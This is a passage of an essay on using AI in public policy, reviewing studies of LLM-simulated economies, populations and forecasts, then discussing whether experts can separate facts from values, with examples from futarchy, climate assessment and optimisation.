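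*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households over 120 months in an economy with wages, prices, savings and interest rates. A language model decides how much each household works and spends, and reviews its past decisions every quarter. A second model sets the taxes. The paper compares these taxes with Saez taxes, the federal schedule and no taxes, scoring each by equality times productivity. The four scores diverged gradually. The language model's taxes had no clear advantage for the first 40 months but scored highest after that. Under them, unemployment was between 2% and 5%, similar to the Saez and federal taxes, and inflation was about 8%, higher than under the Saez taxes.

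In the AI Economist, the untaxed economy always had the highest productivity, because workers kept everything they earned. In TaxAgent, the untaxed economy had the lowest, with unemployment above 10%. Some of the difference may come from definitions, since TaxAgent measures productivity by households' average wealth. Even so, the two simulators give opposite results on whether taxing and redistributing income raises or lowers productivity, which is one of the main things a finance minister would want to know. Neither team reports checking its simulated economy against what happened after a real tax change.

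### Simulated people against real ones

Some researchers have made that kind of check in other areas of policy. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, a study from the consultancy PwC, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) tried to predict how much people in the United Arab Emirates moved around during the COVID-19 pandemic. A language model played ten residents and estimated how likely each was to go to work, shop or stay at home under a given level of restrictions. The researchers averaged the answers, used a year of Google's location data to convert them into changes in movement, and tested the predictions on a later period. The average error was 20.7% lower than a standard statistical model's.

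Most of that advantage came from one category. For workplaces, the simulated residents had an error of 7.6 percentage points, against 70.5 for the statistical model, which had evidently broken down. The simulation was worse in three of the other five categories: grocery shopping, public transport and time at home. Across those five, its average error was 29.4, which is 18% higher than the statistical model's 24.9. The simulation also depended heavily on the conversion step, without which its average error was 78.3. With ten residents and ten test dates, the study is too small to be strong evidence for either method.

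A harder test is whether simulated people can predict the *difference* a policy makes. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) used two field trials that had tried to raise COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. Official records showed who had been vaccinated. The researchers simulated the participants with GPT-4o and four smaller open models, some of which they trained on earlier vaccination studies.

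Without data from the trial itself, the models mispredicted vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the participants set aside to test the models. The four models trained on earlier studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. An official who ran only one of them could have concluded that the payment sharply increased vaccination or that it reduced it.

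The researchers then trained the models on pilot data from a fifth of each trial's participants. The predicted vaccination rates became accurate, but the predicted effects mostly reproduced the pilot's errors. The pilot happened to show an effect of only 1.6 points for the Swedish payment, and models trained on the pilot alone estimated 1.6 to 2.8. Across all the Swedish treatments, their forecasts were no better than assuming no treatment would have any effect, though the trials were noisy enough that even perfect forecasts might not have clearly beaten that assumption. Still, a model can evidently learn how many people get vaccinated without learning what would change their minds, which is what a government needs to know when choosing between policies.

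Other tests are somewhat more encouraging. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found that simulated subjects got the direction of effects right across three foreign-policy experiments, although they could misjudge the size. That may be enough for deciding which ideas to test on people, the use the researchers propose. It is not enough for weighing a policy's benefit against its cost. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) adds that simulated groups can match the outcome of human groups while the individuals in them behave differently. A match on the total may then fail to hold once the policy changes, and it does not show that the simulation is right about who gains and who loses. (Simulated publics also misrepresent some groups more than others.)

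### Asking for the forecast directly

Most of these tests used models that are now old or small. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used recent models and did not simulate a population. She gave them the detailed plans that economists often publish before running an experiment, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models had no internet access. To keep them from recalling the answers, she used only results first published in 2026, after each model's training cut-off. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

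The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from the 21 latest papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the published result. On a school test where scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, that would be about 5 points. Small errors are easier to achieve when most effects are small, so the comparison with simple guesses is more informative:

| Forecast | Median error | Average squared error |
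|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| Always zero | not given | 0.040 |

So the model's squared error was just over half that of predicting no effect. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models it did so 75% to 83% of the time. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so the ranges could help officials decide which policies most need a trial. GPT-5.1, the oldest model, was clearly the worst, and the newer ones differed little.

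This is the best evidence so far that AI can forecast what a policy will do, and it suggests that the failures in Ghana and Sweden were due partly to older models and partly to method. But nearly all the studies were randomised experiments with well-written plans, which Vivalt notes may be the easiest to forecast. Most of the 14,103 questions she first extracted from the plans had no clear matching number in the finished paper. An experiment on a few thousand people also does not usually capture how a new national tax schedule would change wages and prices for everybody. Vivalt did not ask human experts the same questions. She argues that where no trial exists, the forecasts need only beat the guesses officials would otherwise make, which seems right.

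Language models have also become good at forecasting events such as elections. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several are now about as accurate as superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. In any case, predicting whether a government will pass a law is different from predicting its effects.

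### Does simulated debate help?

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forecasts improve when separate AI agents represent industry, regulators and campaigners and debate one another. It used PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies and 711 published expert analyses. Models were given material dated before each decision and had to predict whether a bill would pass, which groups it would affect, and whether each of those groups would benefit or be harmed.

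For the last of these tasks, the researchers compared two set-ups on 153 policies and 34 kinds of stakeholder. One used a single prompt to ask about all the stakeholders together, and the other gave each stakeholder its own agent. On a scale from 0 to 1 that counts benefits and harms equally, the single prompt scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher with all three models. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise them once changed the score by at most 0.02. The single prompt probably did better because whether a rule helps chipmakers depends partly on how it affects their customers and rivals, and an agent that considers only chipmakers has less information to judge by.

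Longer conversations did not help either. In a test on 20 policies, 20 rounds of targeted messages lowered the score by 0.09, and 20 rounds of messages to everyone lowered it by 0.04. Formal debate left the score at 0.73, mainly because the agents changed only 4% of their answers. Sixteen worked examples from earlier policies were more useful, and so was training. On a related task with broader groups, a small model trained on past cases beat much larger untrained models by at least 0.17.

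Another experiment suggests that these conversations are a poor guide to real politics because their results depend a good deal on the prompt. When one agent pitched a plan to another, the second adopted it 35.5% of the time, compared with 5.8% when there was no proposal. But when the researchers listed the plan as an available option, with no argument for it, the rate was 40.5%, so the arguments did not detectably increase adoption. Instructions had a similar effect on alliances. In a simulation of American controls on chip exports, none of 77 proposed coalitions joined American and Chinese actors, but 37 of 72 did after the researchers asked agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc.

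A rule based only on whether a bill was American and federal scored 0.86 at predicting whether it would pass, where guessing scores 0.5. A model given the bill's text scored lower, at 0.80. The model reached 0.89 when it also had a record of earlier events, such as previous steps in the legislature, but 64% of the bills had no such record.

PolicyCast mainly tested GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all well behind current models. The training data for some of them included facts from after the decisions they were meant to forecast. To compare set-ups, PolicyCast scored forecasts against benefits and harms that another language model had extracted from expert commentary, so the scores measure agreement with analysts, who may be wrong about what a policy will do. Newer models might make better use of debate, but that would need to be tested.

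*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) points out that a government adopts one option and never observes what the others would have done. Even when a system has a good record on past policies, officials can check only its forecasts for the policies they chose, not the forecasts that persuaded them to reject the others. Experiments such as those in Vivalt's sample partly avoid this problem because they have a comparison group, which a coastal plan or a national tax system usually lacks.

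### When the model's opinion becomes the score

In the systems above, the AI predicts what people will do. It can also judge how good the result is, and a computer can then search for the policies that the AI rates highest. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, did this for three harms that generative AI might cause in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the possible measures. There were 31 for political manipulation alone, which makes 2^31, or about 2.1 billion, combinations. The researchers searched these with a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search. Each set gets a score:

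```
F = α × (harm reduction) − β × (cost) + γ × (public preference)
```

The public preference figures came from a survey, and the researchers rated the costs themselves. For harm reduction, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. Another model then rated how severe the harm was in each version and how many people it affected. On 18 test stories, its ratings followed the average human ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79 for severity. On an earlier, larger set, individual raters had hardly agreed with one another.

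Barnett and her co-authors fix the weights before searching, where a Pareto search would leave the trade-offs until afterwards. They argue that this forces users to state their priorities openly. These are some of the results, averaged over the three harms:

| Harm reduction (α) | Low cost (β) | Public preference (γ) | Measures chosen | Fall in severity (on a 1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1.76 |
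| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 |

Equal weights, which might seem neutral, produced the shortest list. For political manipulation, its only measure was that technology companies should be open about how they collect and use data. This is partly because the formula adds up the costs of all the measures but averages their popularity, so every extra measure makes a set more expensive and hardly any makes it more popular. The researchers chose averaging to avoid rewarding sets that included everything. Someone who saw only the recommendation could easily mistake it for a finding that one measure is enough.

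There is also some reason to doubt the harm scores. One measure lowered severity by 1.28 points on average, and going from three measures to eleven lowered it by only another 0.09. A few measures may account for most of the possible reduction, or a model that has to rewrite a story with a policy in force may tend to write a happier story whatever the policy. Barnett and her colleagues say that they measure perceived harm, not actual harm, and that the results should start a discussion among policymakers. When the cost weight was set to zero, the search often picked measures that the experts had judged illegal or technically impossible.

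### What officials use now

The AI tools that British officials have been trying are much more modest. Policy Atlas, from the innovation charity Nesta, finds and summarises research on what other countries have done about a problem. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026) reports pilots on live policy questions with 40 users in the health department and 10 in the Cabinet Office. Users said that the tool saved a lot of time in finding evidence, but one research officer added that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before.

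Nesta gathered this testimony about its own product, and the pilots did not measure whether the advice got better. The tool can still influence which options a department considers. A former Cabinet Office official complained to Nesta of "the parochial nature of UK policy". A search of foreign examples can add options that a department would not have thought of, but an example that the tool misses may never reach the long list.

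Officials also use language models to read documents in bulk, for instance the responses to a consultation. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes a Cambridge study in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle compared four ways of finding the main themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI:

| Method | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Five experts reading closely | the benchmark for depth |
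| A statistical model that groups words | 14 rough topics, with no quotations |
| An analyst working with a customised GPT-4 | 713 labelled points, grouped into 12 themes |
| A script that sent every document to GPT | 473 labelled points, grouped into 9 themes |

All four covered the same broad areas, such as human rights and security. The experts noticed unstated assumptions and connections that the AI missed. Turobov and Coyle preferred the analyst working with GPT-4 as the default, although this approach sometimes produced spurious output and needed checking throughout. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four, since each balanced speed, cost, depth and control differently.

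The script, which looked like the most automatic of the methods, first produced 57 overlapping themes, and the researchers wrote the rules that merged them into nine. With other rules, a concern raised in many documents could have had its own heading or disappeared into a broader one, and a minister reading the summary would not have noticed the difference. Turobov and Coyle want a named official in each department to approve the method and be accountable for it. Better models would not remove this need, because someone would still have to decide which themes belong together.

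## Can experts map consequences and leave the values to others?

A script that groups consultation responses and a flood model that counts damage in dollars both contain decisions that nobody voted on. These decisions give experts power, and the usual way to limit it is for experts to work out what each policy would do while the public or its representatives say what they want. Philosophers discuss this as a division between facts and values. If the division holds, a town can use a very powerful forecasting system without giving up any say over its aims.

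Three proposals apply the idea on a large scale. Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch's is for climate policy, the economist Robin Hanson's is for reforming national government, and David Dalrymple's is for using very capable AI safely.

| Proposal | Who sets the ends | Who predicts | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartography of pathways | The public and policymakers, who may revise the ends after seeing the consequences | Researchers, with help from stakeholders | Policymakers, after a public debate |
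| Futarchy | Elected representatives, who define a measure of national welfare | Traders in betting markets | Nobody separately: a policy becomes law if market prices favour it |
| Open Agency Architecture | Stakeholders, with AI helping them to state their wishes | AI systems, whose models people review | Stakeholders, who accept or reject a compromise that an algorithm proposes |

### How each proposal works

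In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) compare researchers to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. Edenhofer co-chaired the group that reviewed ways of cutting emissions for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. He and Kowarsch reject the common arrangement in which politicians set a goal and experts look for the best way to reach it. They argue that nobody can judge a goal without knowing what reaching it would involve.

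Suppose governments want to keep warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, and use carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. The cheapest route might rely heavily on bioenergy, which is fuel made from plants. Clearing land to grow those plants can release greenhouse gases, and using farmland for them can raise food prices. Burning less coal and oil would also make the air cleaner. Once people see these effects, they may want to add food security to the goals, change how much each goal counts, or even reconsider the 2°C limit.

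In the cartography model, researchers and stakeholders first define the problem together. The researchers then map several policy routes that reflect rival political positions, and the public debates them before policymakers choose. Afterwards, researchers study the effects of the chosen policy and use what they learn to begin the next assessment. The IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions partly followed this model, exploring several levels of ambition without recommending one. Edenhofer and Kowarsch wanted later reports to compare worlds that warm by 1.5, 2 and 3.5°C, including the effects on other goals. They expected this work to be slow, partly because researchers knew little about what existing climate policies had achieved, and many governments would probably prefer not to know.

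Hanson (2000) starts from a different complaint, that democracies adopt policies somebody could have told them were bad. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* proposes a form of government he calls futarchy. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, "GDP+", and oversee its measurement. A very simple version averages the square root of GDP over all future years, discounting later years by a few per cent a year. Representatives could add lifespan, leisure or the environment, or give some groups more weight than others. Traders then bet on how proposed policies would affect GDP+.

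Suppose the welfare measure, GDP+, runs from 0 to 1 and the proposal is a carbon tax. In one market, people trade an asset that will eventually pay the measured value of GDP+ in dollars, and the market cancels the trades if the government does not adopt the tax. A second market for the same asset cancels its trades if the government does adopt the tax. If the price settles at $0.62 in the first market and $0.60 in the second, traders expect welfare to be higher with the tax. If that difference is clear enough, the tax becomes law.

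Futarchy in this form goes beyond decision support because no minister weighs the result, although Hanson also considers markets that only advise. He describes the scheme as neutral between ideologies. In *Futarchy*, a short summary, he writes that it could lead to "an extreme socialism" or to a state that does very little, depending on what voters want and what traders expect to work. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said he wants to change how governments gather information but "leave the value part alone".

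As evidence, Hanson cites election betting markets that beat opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. That is a good record for forecasting elections, but it is weaker evidence that markets can forecast the effects of policies, because a rejected policy never produces a result to check the price against.

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple (writing as davidad) gives both forecasting and planning to AI systems but keeps the two apart. AI "modellers" build a description of how the world works, which people check much as programmers review one another's code. AI "elicitors" help stakeholders express what they want in the terms of that model. Some elicitors look for futures that satisfy everything stakeholders have asked for but that they would still hate, which can reveal what they forgot to mention. Other software searches for plans, calculates how good each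 one would be for each stakeholder, and picks a compromise on the Pareto frontier. The stakeholders compare this compromise with what would happen otherwise and decide whether to go ahead, for example by a weighted majority vote.

Dalrymple has since described the draft as largely outdated. Its successor is Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems because general models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), its director, Nora Ammann, set out a new plan to concentrate on tools for mathematical modelling and proof, first for cybersecurity and later for uses that include planning tools. She treats the question of values as an open problem. Someone has to choose an acceptable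 level of risk, and she wants the people affected to have a legitimate part in that choice.

### When is the evidence strong enough?

Hanson and Dalrymple both need forecasts that do not already contain someone's values. The classic argument against this comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Philosophers now call it the *argument from inductive risk*, meaning the risk of accepting a hypothesis that is false or rejecting one that is true. It runs as follows:

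1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Judging how bad a mistake would be is an ethical judgement, so scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner's examples are a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Most people would want much stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. Rudner thought this argument was better than the usual ones, which are that scientists choose their topics and have personal biases. A critic can reply that choosing a topic happens before the science starts, and that good scientists try to keep their biases out. But even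 a perfectly unbiased scientist has to decide when to accept a hypothesis, and that decision is part of the science.

A flood warning shows how this works in numbers. Suppose the river is rising in the invented town, and the forecasters have to say whether the mill quarter will flood tonight. Evacuating the quarter costs £300,000 whether or not the water comes. If it comes without a warning, it does £2.5 million of harm that an evacuation would have prevented. If *p* is the chance of a flood, a warning is worthwhile when:

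```
p × £2,500,000 > £300,000,   which means   p > 0.12
```

The model gives a 10% chance of flooding, so a forecaster who uses this threshold reports that no flood is expected. A second forecaster gives more weight to injuries and deaths and puts the preventable harm at £5 million, which lowers the threshold to 6% and makes the same 10% enough for a warning. A third, worried about moving frail residents at night, puts the cost of evacuation at £500,000 and so needs a chance of 20%. All three accept the model's estimate, but residents who hear only "flood" or "no flood" cannot tell whose judgement of the costs they are following. A map that draws a line around the "flood zone" has the same problem, because someone chose how likely a flood must be for a house to fall inside the line.

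### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepts most of Rudner's reasoning but rejects the first step. He argues that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The same probability of contamination might be low enough for the monkey and too high for the child. A scientist who gives a single verdict of safe or unsafe for both uses is then bound to serve one of them badly. Always using the strictest standard does not help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each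 make the right decision.

The town is in the same position. A riverside hospital might move its patients if the chance of a flood is above 2%, while a football club might call off its match only above 30%. A 10% forecast is useful to both, but a plain yes or no would mislead one of them.

Rudner had anticipated this answer. He wrote that a scientist who reports a chance of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the chance is 10%, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey replied that it is no more a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis than any other. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it does not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without assigning them probabilities.

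Jeffrey seems to be right about the final step. Neither forecasters nor a good decision-support system has to choose the council's threshold. The system can be useful without reporting a probability. For the three flood plans, it was enough to report the range of probabilities over which plan B had the lowest average cost.

### Where the probability comes from

The philosopher Heather Douglas applied the argument to earlier stages of research. *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (Douglas 1998) examines the science behind the regulation of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. In traditional risk regulation, experts estimate the size of a risk, and then officials negotiate over whether and how to reduce it. Douglas argues that the experts' estimate, which draws on studies of exposed people, laboratory animals and biochemistry, is not free of values.

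In the animal studies, for example, pathologists examine slides of tissue from exposed rats and decide which growths are cancerous. Some growths are borderline. Counting them as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to unnecessarily strict rules, while leaving them out makes it look safer and may lead to rules that are too weak. The count goes into the estimated risk, but a regulator who receives only the final probability does not see the pathologist's choice.

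The town's 10% could have been reached in a similar way. Suppose the forecasters looked up 50 past storms like tonight's, and the river flooded the mill quarter in five of them. In two others there was water in the streets, but the records do not show whether it came from the river or from blocked drains. If the forecasters count those two as floods, the chance is 7 in 50, or 14%, which is above the council's threshold of 12%. If they count them as dry, it is 10%. Leaving both storms out is also a choice, and gives 5 in 48, or 10.4%. Even if the forecasters follow Jeffrey's advice and report a probability without accepting any hypothesis, how they treat these two storms can determine whether the council evacuates.

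Building a simulator that learns from data requires similar choices. If its developers train it to keep the average error low across all streets, it could do well overall but badly on the few streets where the water is deep enough to drown someone. Training it to be most accurate on those streets would make sense if deaths matter most, but it might then be less accurate about damage elsewhere.

Experts still should not believe something because they would like it to be true. The forecasters' fear of a flood is not evidence that the water came from the river. Douglas argues that the consequences of error should affect only how much evidence a scientist demands. *Inductive Risk*, a paper on the argument, quotes her advice to weigh those consequences and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

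Brian MacGillivray disagreed in 2019, arguing that risk assessors should aim only to describe reality correctly, and that values should enter later, in an explicit analysis of the decision. Hicks, Magnus and Wright concede in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019) that his criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method or general rule can settle. The two doubtful storms are a small example. The forecasters cannot decide how to count them just by aiming at the truth, because the records that would settle the matter do not exist.

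### Hedging the claims

Gregor Betz, another philosopher, defended the value-free ideal in 2013 by recommending that scientists hedge. The forecasters can say that the chance is between 10% and 14%, depending on how one counts two badly recorded storms, instead of choosing one figure. If that is still open to doubt, they can weaken the claim further. Betz argues that some claims are so secure that nobody would seriously question them, however much was at stake. Accepting such a claim does not require a fresh judgement about how bad it would be to be wrong, and he thinks suitably hedged findings can be this secure and still be useful to policymakers.

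This works rather well in the town. The hospital should move its patients whether the chance is 10% or 14%, and the football club can play in either case. Only the council, with its threshold of 12%, gets no clear answer. But it learns that its decision depends on two old storms, which a single figure of 10% would have hidden, and it can ask what people remember of the storms or decide to be cautious.

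The method has limits, though. A realistic flood model involves many doubtful choices. With 20 choices and two reasonable options for each, the model has more than a million versions, and the analysts will run only some of them. To decide which choices to vary, they have to judge which errors would matter. Hedging can also go too far. Few people would dispute that the chance of a flood tonight is between 1% and 60%, but a council could do very little with that range. If the analysts give a narrower one, they accept some risk that the truth lies outside it, so they still face Rudner's question about how much risk is acceptable, in a milder form.

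Hedging also cannot determine which consequences to calculate, a separate matter from the value judgements in the objective itself. Even a cautious estimate of property damage leaves out the oyster beds. Edenhofer and Kowarsch add that much of the vocabulary of policy research, including "efficiency", "risk" and "development", describes and evaluates at the same time. A finding that one route is more efficient than another depends on a judgement about which costs to count.

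### What is left of the division

Douglas's argument rules out a strict division, in which experts hand over a finished map of consequences with no values in it, but allows a weaker one. Experts can leave the thresholds and weights to others, give ranges instead of single figures, say which assumptions change the answer, and revise their forecasts when decision-makers question one of those assumptions. Values still affect the forecasts, but people with the authority to judge those values can find and change them. This division settles who has the final say without requiring facts and values to be completely separate. It works only if the important assumptions are few enough for a council to examine and somebody tells the council about them.

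Futarchy handles Rudner's argument surprisingly well. A policy passes only if the market "clearly" favours it, so someone has to define "clearly". Hanson suggests, for example, a price difference of at least twice the gap between buying and selling prices in each of two consecutive weeks. A strict rule like this blocks some good policies, but a looser one would let more bad policies through. He would therefore start with a strict rule and let traders approve a looser one if they expect it to raise national welfare. The standard of evidence then depends on the values that the representatives wrote into GDP+, as Rudner's argument implies it should.

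Douglas's argument is harder for Hanson to answer. Traders are paid according to *measured* welfare, and the agencies that measure it have to classify doubtful cases just as pathologists do. Hanson acknowledges that policies could exploit errors in the measure instead of making people better off. He suggests having several agencies measure welfare independently and using the median, which protects against a careless or corrupt agency but not against a convention all the agencies share.

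In the Open Agency Architecture, the modellers are supposed to be "purely descriptive". The system allows for their errors by testing each plan against a set of possible models and looking for ways it could go wrong. But someone has to decide how large that set should be, and this determines how cautious the system is, because adding more pessimistic models rules out more plans. A computer-checked proof could show that a plan keeps the chance of a disaster below 1% in every model in the set, but people would still have chosen both the 1% and the set. Ammann similarly argues that as computers take over more of the proving, people have to examine the specifications and assumptions most carefully, because the trustworthiness of the result depends on them.

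### Can people say what they want in advance?

Edenhofer and Kowarsch disagree with Hanson more fundamentally about whether people know what they want before they see what it would involve. Hanson has the representatives settle the measure of welfare first, and the markets are not allowed to approve policies that would substantially change it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think the main purpose of mapping consequences is to let people change their minds about their goals.

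Suppose GDP+ includes income and carbon emissions but not food prices. Traders might correctly predict that a large bioenergy subsidy would raise GDP+, and the subsidy would become law. In the cartography model, researchers would ideally have shown that the subsidy would probably raise food prices, and the public could have made affordable food a goal before the vote.

Hanson has partly provided for this. In his more detailed design, a second market can veto a policy by predicting that it would lower welfare as representatives will define it in, say, a year. Someone who noticed the omission of food could bet that the representatives would soon correct it. He also expects representatives to build the measure gradually, by looking at real or imaginary choices and asking where the current definition goes wrong. That is very close to judging ends by their consequences. Dalrymple's elicitors do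 something similar when they show people futures that meet all their stated wishes but are still awful. So neither design really depends on people getting their values right the first time.

There is still a good reason to want fixed goals. A government that can revise its goals whenever the costs become clear can abandon any inconvenient goal and describe this as learning. Experts also gain influence, since a route looks worse if they chart more of its side effects. Edenhofer and Kowarsch recognise this danger and quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They propose involving policymakers and stakeholders in selecting the routes. They also admit that the map cannot show how to weigh one goal against another, which they leave to a social welfare function and fair democratic procedures.

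The evidence from practice mostly favours Edenhofer and Kowarsch on whether people can state their ends in advance. When residents of Longyearbyen used the sliders, they chose much more expensive energy systems than they said they would accept when asked directly. The gap does not show which answer better reflects what they wanted. But a planner who had fixed the objective from the direct answer would have excluded most of the systems that residents chose.

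Louisiana's planners also changed their objective after seeing the results it produced, and began counting structural damage as well as dollar damage. By then the state had adopted two plans under the old measure.

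## Which value judgements does an objective function contain?

Louisiana's planners changed one measure in their objective function, but an objective function involves several other choices about values. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, follow an optimisation from the first model to the final decision and look for these choices. Whoever builds the model has to settle what to include, how to combine different people's gains, how to weigh one objective against another, what to treat as a goal and what as a constraint, and which decisions to treat as open. Laufer and his co-authors do not object to optimisation as such. They worry that it looks objective and complete, so that nobody notices an interest the model leaves out. They identify six problems that people tend to neglect:

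| Problem | Example from public policy |
|---|---|
| Values left out, or entered in the wrong role | A developer must include some low-rent homes in a new block, so the most profitable design has exactly the minimum number |
| Decisions wrongly treated as separate | Police software sends patrols to areas with many past arrests, the patrols make more arrests there, and these go into the data |
| Only some people's interests counted | A tax office picks audits to recover as much money as possible and ignores the burden on honest taxpayers |
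| Imprecise or biased measurement | A health-risk score predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, and so recommended extra care for too few Black patients |
| Careless shortcuts in the calculation | Software plans two-thirds of a pumping scheme, and an analyst rounds it down to nothing |
| "Optimal" used as a justification | A government calls a sentencing policy optimal without naming its goal |

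Most of these examples build on examples from Laufer and his co-authors. The tax audit example comes from *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023), a review of machine learning in government.

The pumping scheme is one of the projects the invented town could fund from its £10 million budget. A computer can solve such problems faster if its plans may include fractions of projects, a shortcut called *relaxation*. The best fractional plan is the whole wall plus two-thirds of the pumps, which would avoid £1.3 million of damage a year. Rounding this down leaves only the wall, which would avoid £0.9 million, although the wall and the wetland together would fit the budget and avoid £1.2 million. Laufer and colleagues want analysts to report how far a shortcut's result might be from the true best. Here, no plan made of whole projects can beat the best fractional one, so the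 analyst could easily have told the council that the rounded plan might fall short of the best by up to £0.4 million a year.

Any decision is "optimal" for some objective and some list of options. For example, changing "minimise" to "maximise" in a formula makes the worst plan the optimal one. An official can therefore make a decision first and then write a formula that makes it optimal.

### What to include

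Leaving something out of the score has the same effect as giving it a value of zero. American federal agencies weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff. Agencies traditionally report a payment from one group to another separately, as a *transfer*, because the gain and the loss cancel out. Equitable Growth (2023), an American think tank concerned with inequality, criticised this practice. In 2019 the Trump administration proposed tighter eligibility rules for food aid and, in its analysis, reported billions of dollars in cuts only as a transfer from recipients to the federal government.

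If recipients lose $1 billion in food aid and taxpayers save $1 billion, the sum is zero. But this calculation gives equal weight to a dollar lost by a family that needs help to buy food and a dollar saved by the average taxpayer. It also leaves out the further costs that, as Equitable Growth points out, families often face after losing food aid.

Omissions can be careless or deliberate, and Laufer and colleagues note that the formula looks the same in both cases. A flood model might leave out tenants' belongings because nobody had the data, or because somebody wanted a lower damage estimate for a district with many tenants. The only way to find out which is to ask the people who built the model.

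Including something in an objective function usually means putting a price on it. For deaths, American agencies use the "value of a statistical life", which they estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. According to OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), agencies typically used values of $10 million to $12 million in 2022. A rule that cuts the yearly risk of death by one in a million for two million people prevents two expected deaths a year, so that benefit is valued at $20 million to $24 million. Richer people would pay more to avoid the same risk, but agencies use one figure for everyone. They have no such convention for property, so counting damage in dollars favours protecting expensive houses, as it did in Louisiana.

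### How to combine people's gains

A *social welfare function* combines the well-being of many people into one score for society. Three common versions, with *u*ᵢ as the well-being of person *i*, are:

```
utilitarian                  W = u_1 + u_2 + ... + u_n
priority to the worse-off    W = g(u_1) + g(u_2) + ... + g(u_n)
maximin                      W = the smallest of u_1, u_2, ..., u_n
```

The function *g* rises more and more slowly, as a square root does, so a gain counts for more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Suppose three policies would leave two equally large groups with these levels of well-being (the figures are invented):

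| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Sum of square roots | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 144 | 153 | 15 | 9 |
| Y | 36 | 100 | 136 | 16 | 36 |
| Z | 49 | 64 | 113 | 15 | 49 |

Policy X ranks highest under the utilitarian function, Y under the priority function and Z under maximin. None of the policies dominates another, so a Pareto search would return all three.

Each function has a well-known difficulty. A utilitarian accepts group 1's very low level under X because group 2 gains more than group 1 loses. Maximin ranks Z above even a policy that gave the groups 48 and 1,000. The priority function avoids both extremes, but someone has to choose *g*, and a *g* that flattens out quickly enough gives nearly the same answers as maximin. Utilitarians also object to the priority function because they hold that a unit of well-being is worth the same whoever has it.

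Even a utilitarian has a reason to favour poorer people when the gains are in money, because an extra pound usually does more for someone who has few. If utility has the form that the AI Economist used for its workers, an extra pound adds *y*^(−η) for someone with income *y*. Dividing by the same quantity for someone on the median income *m* gives:

```
weight = (y / m)^(−η)
```

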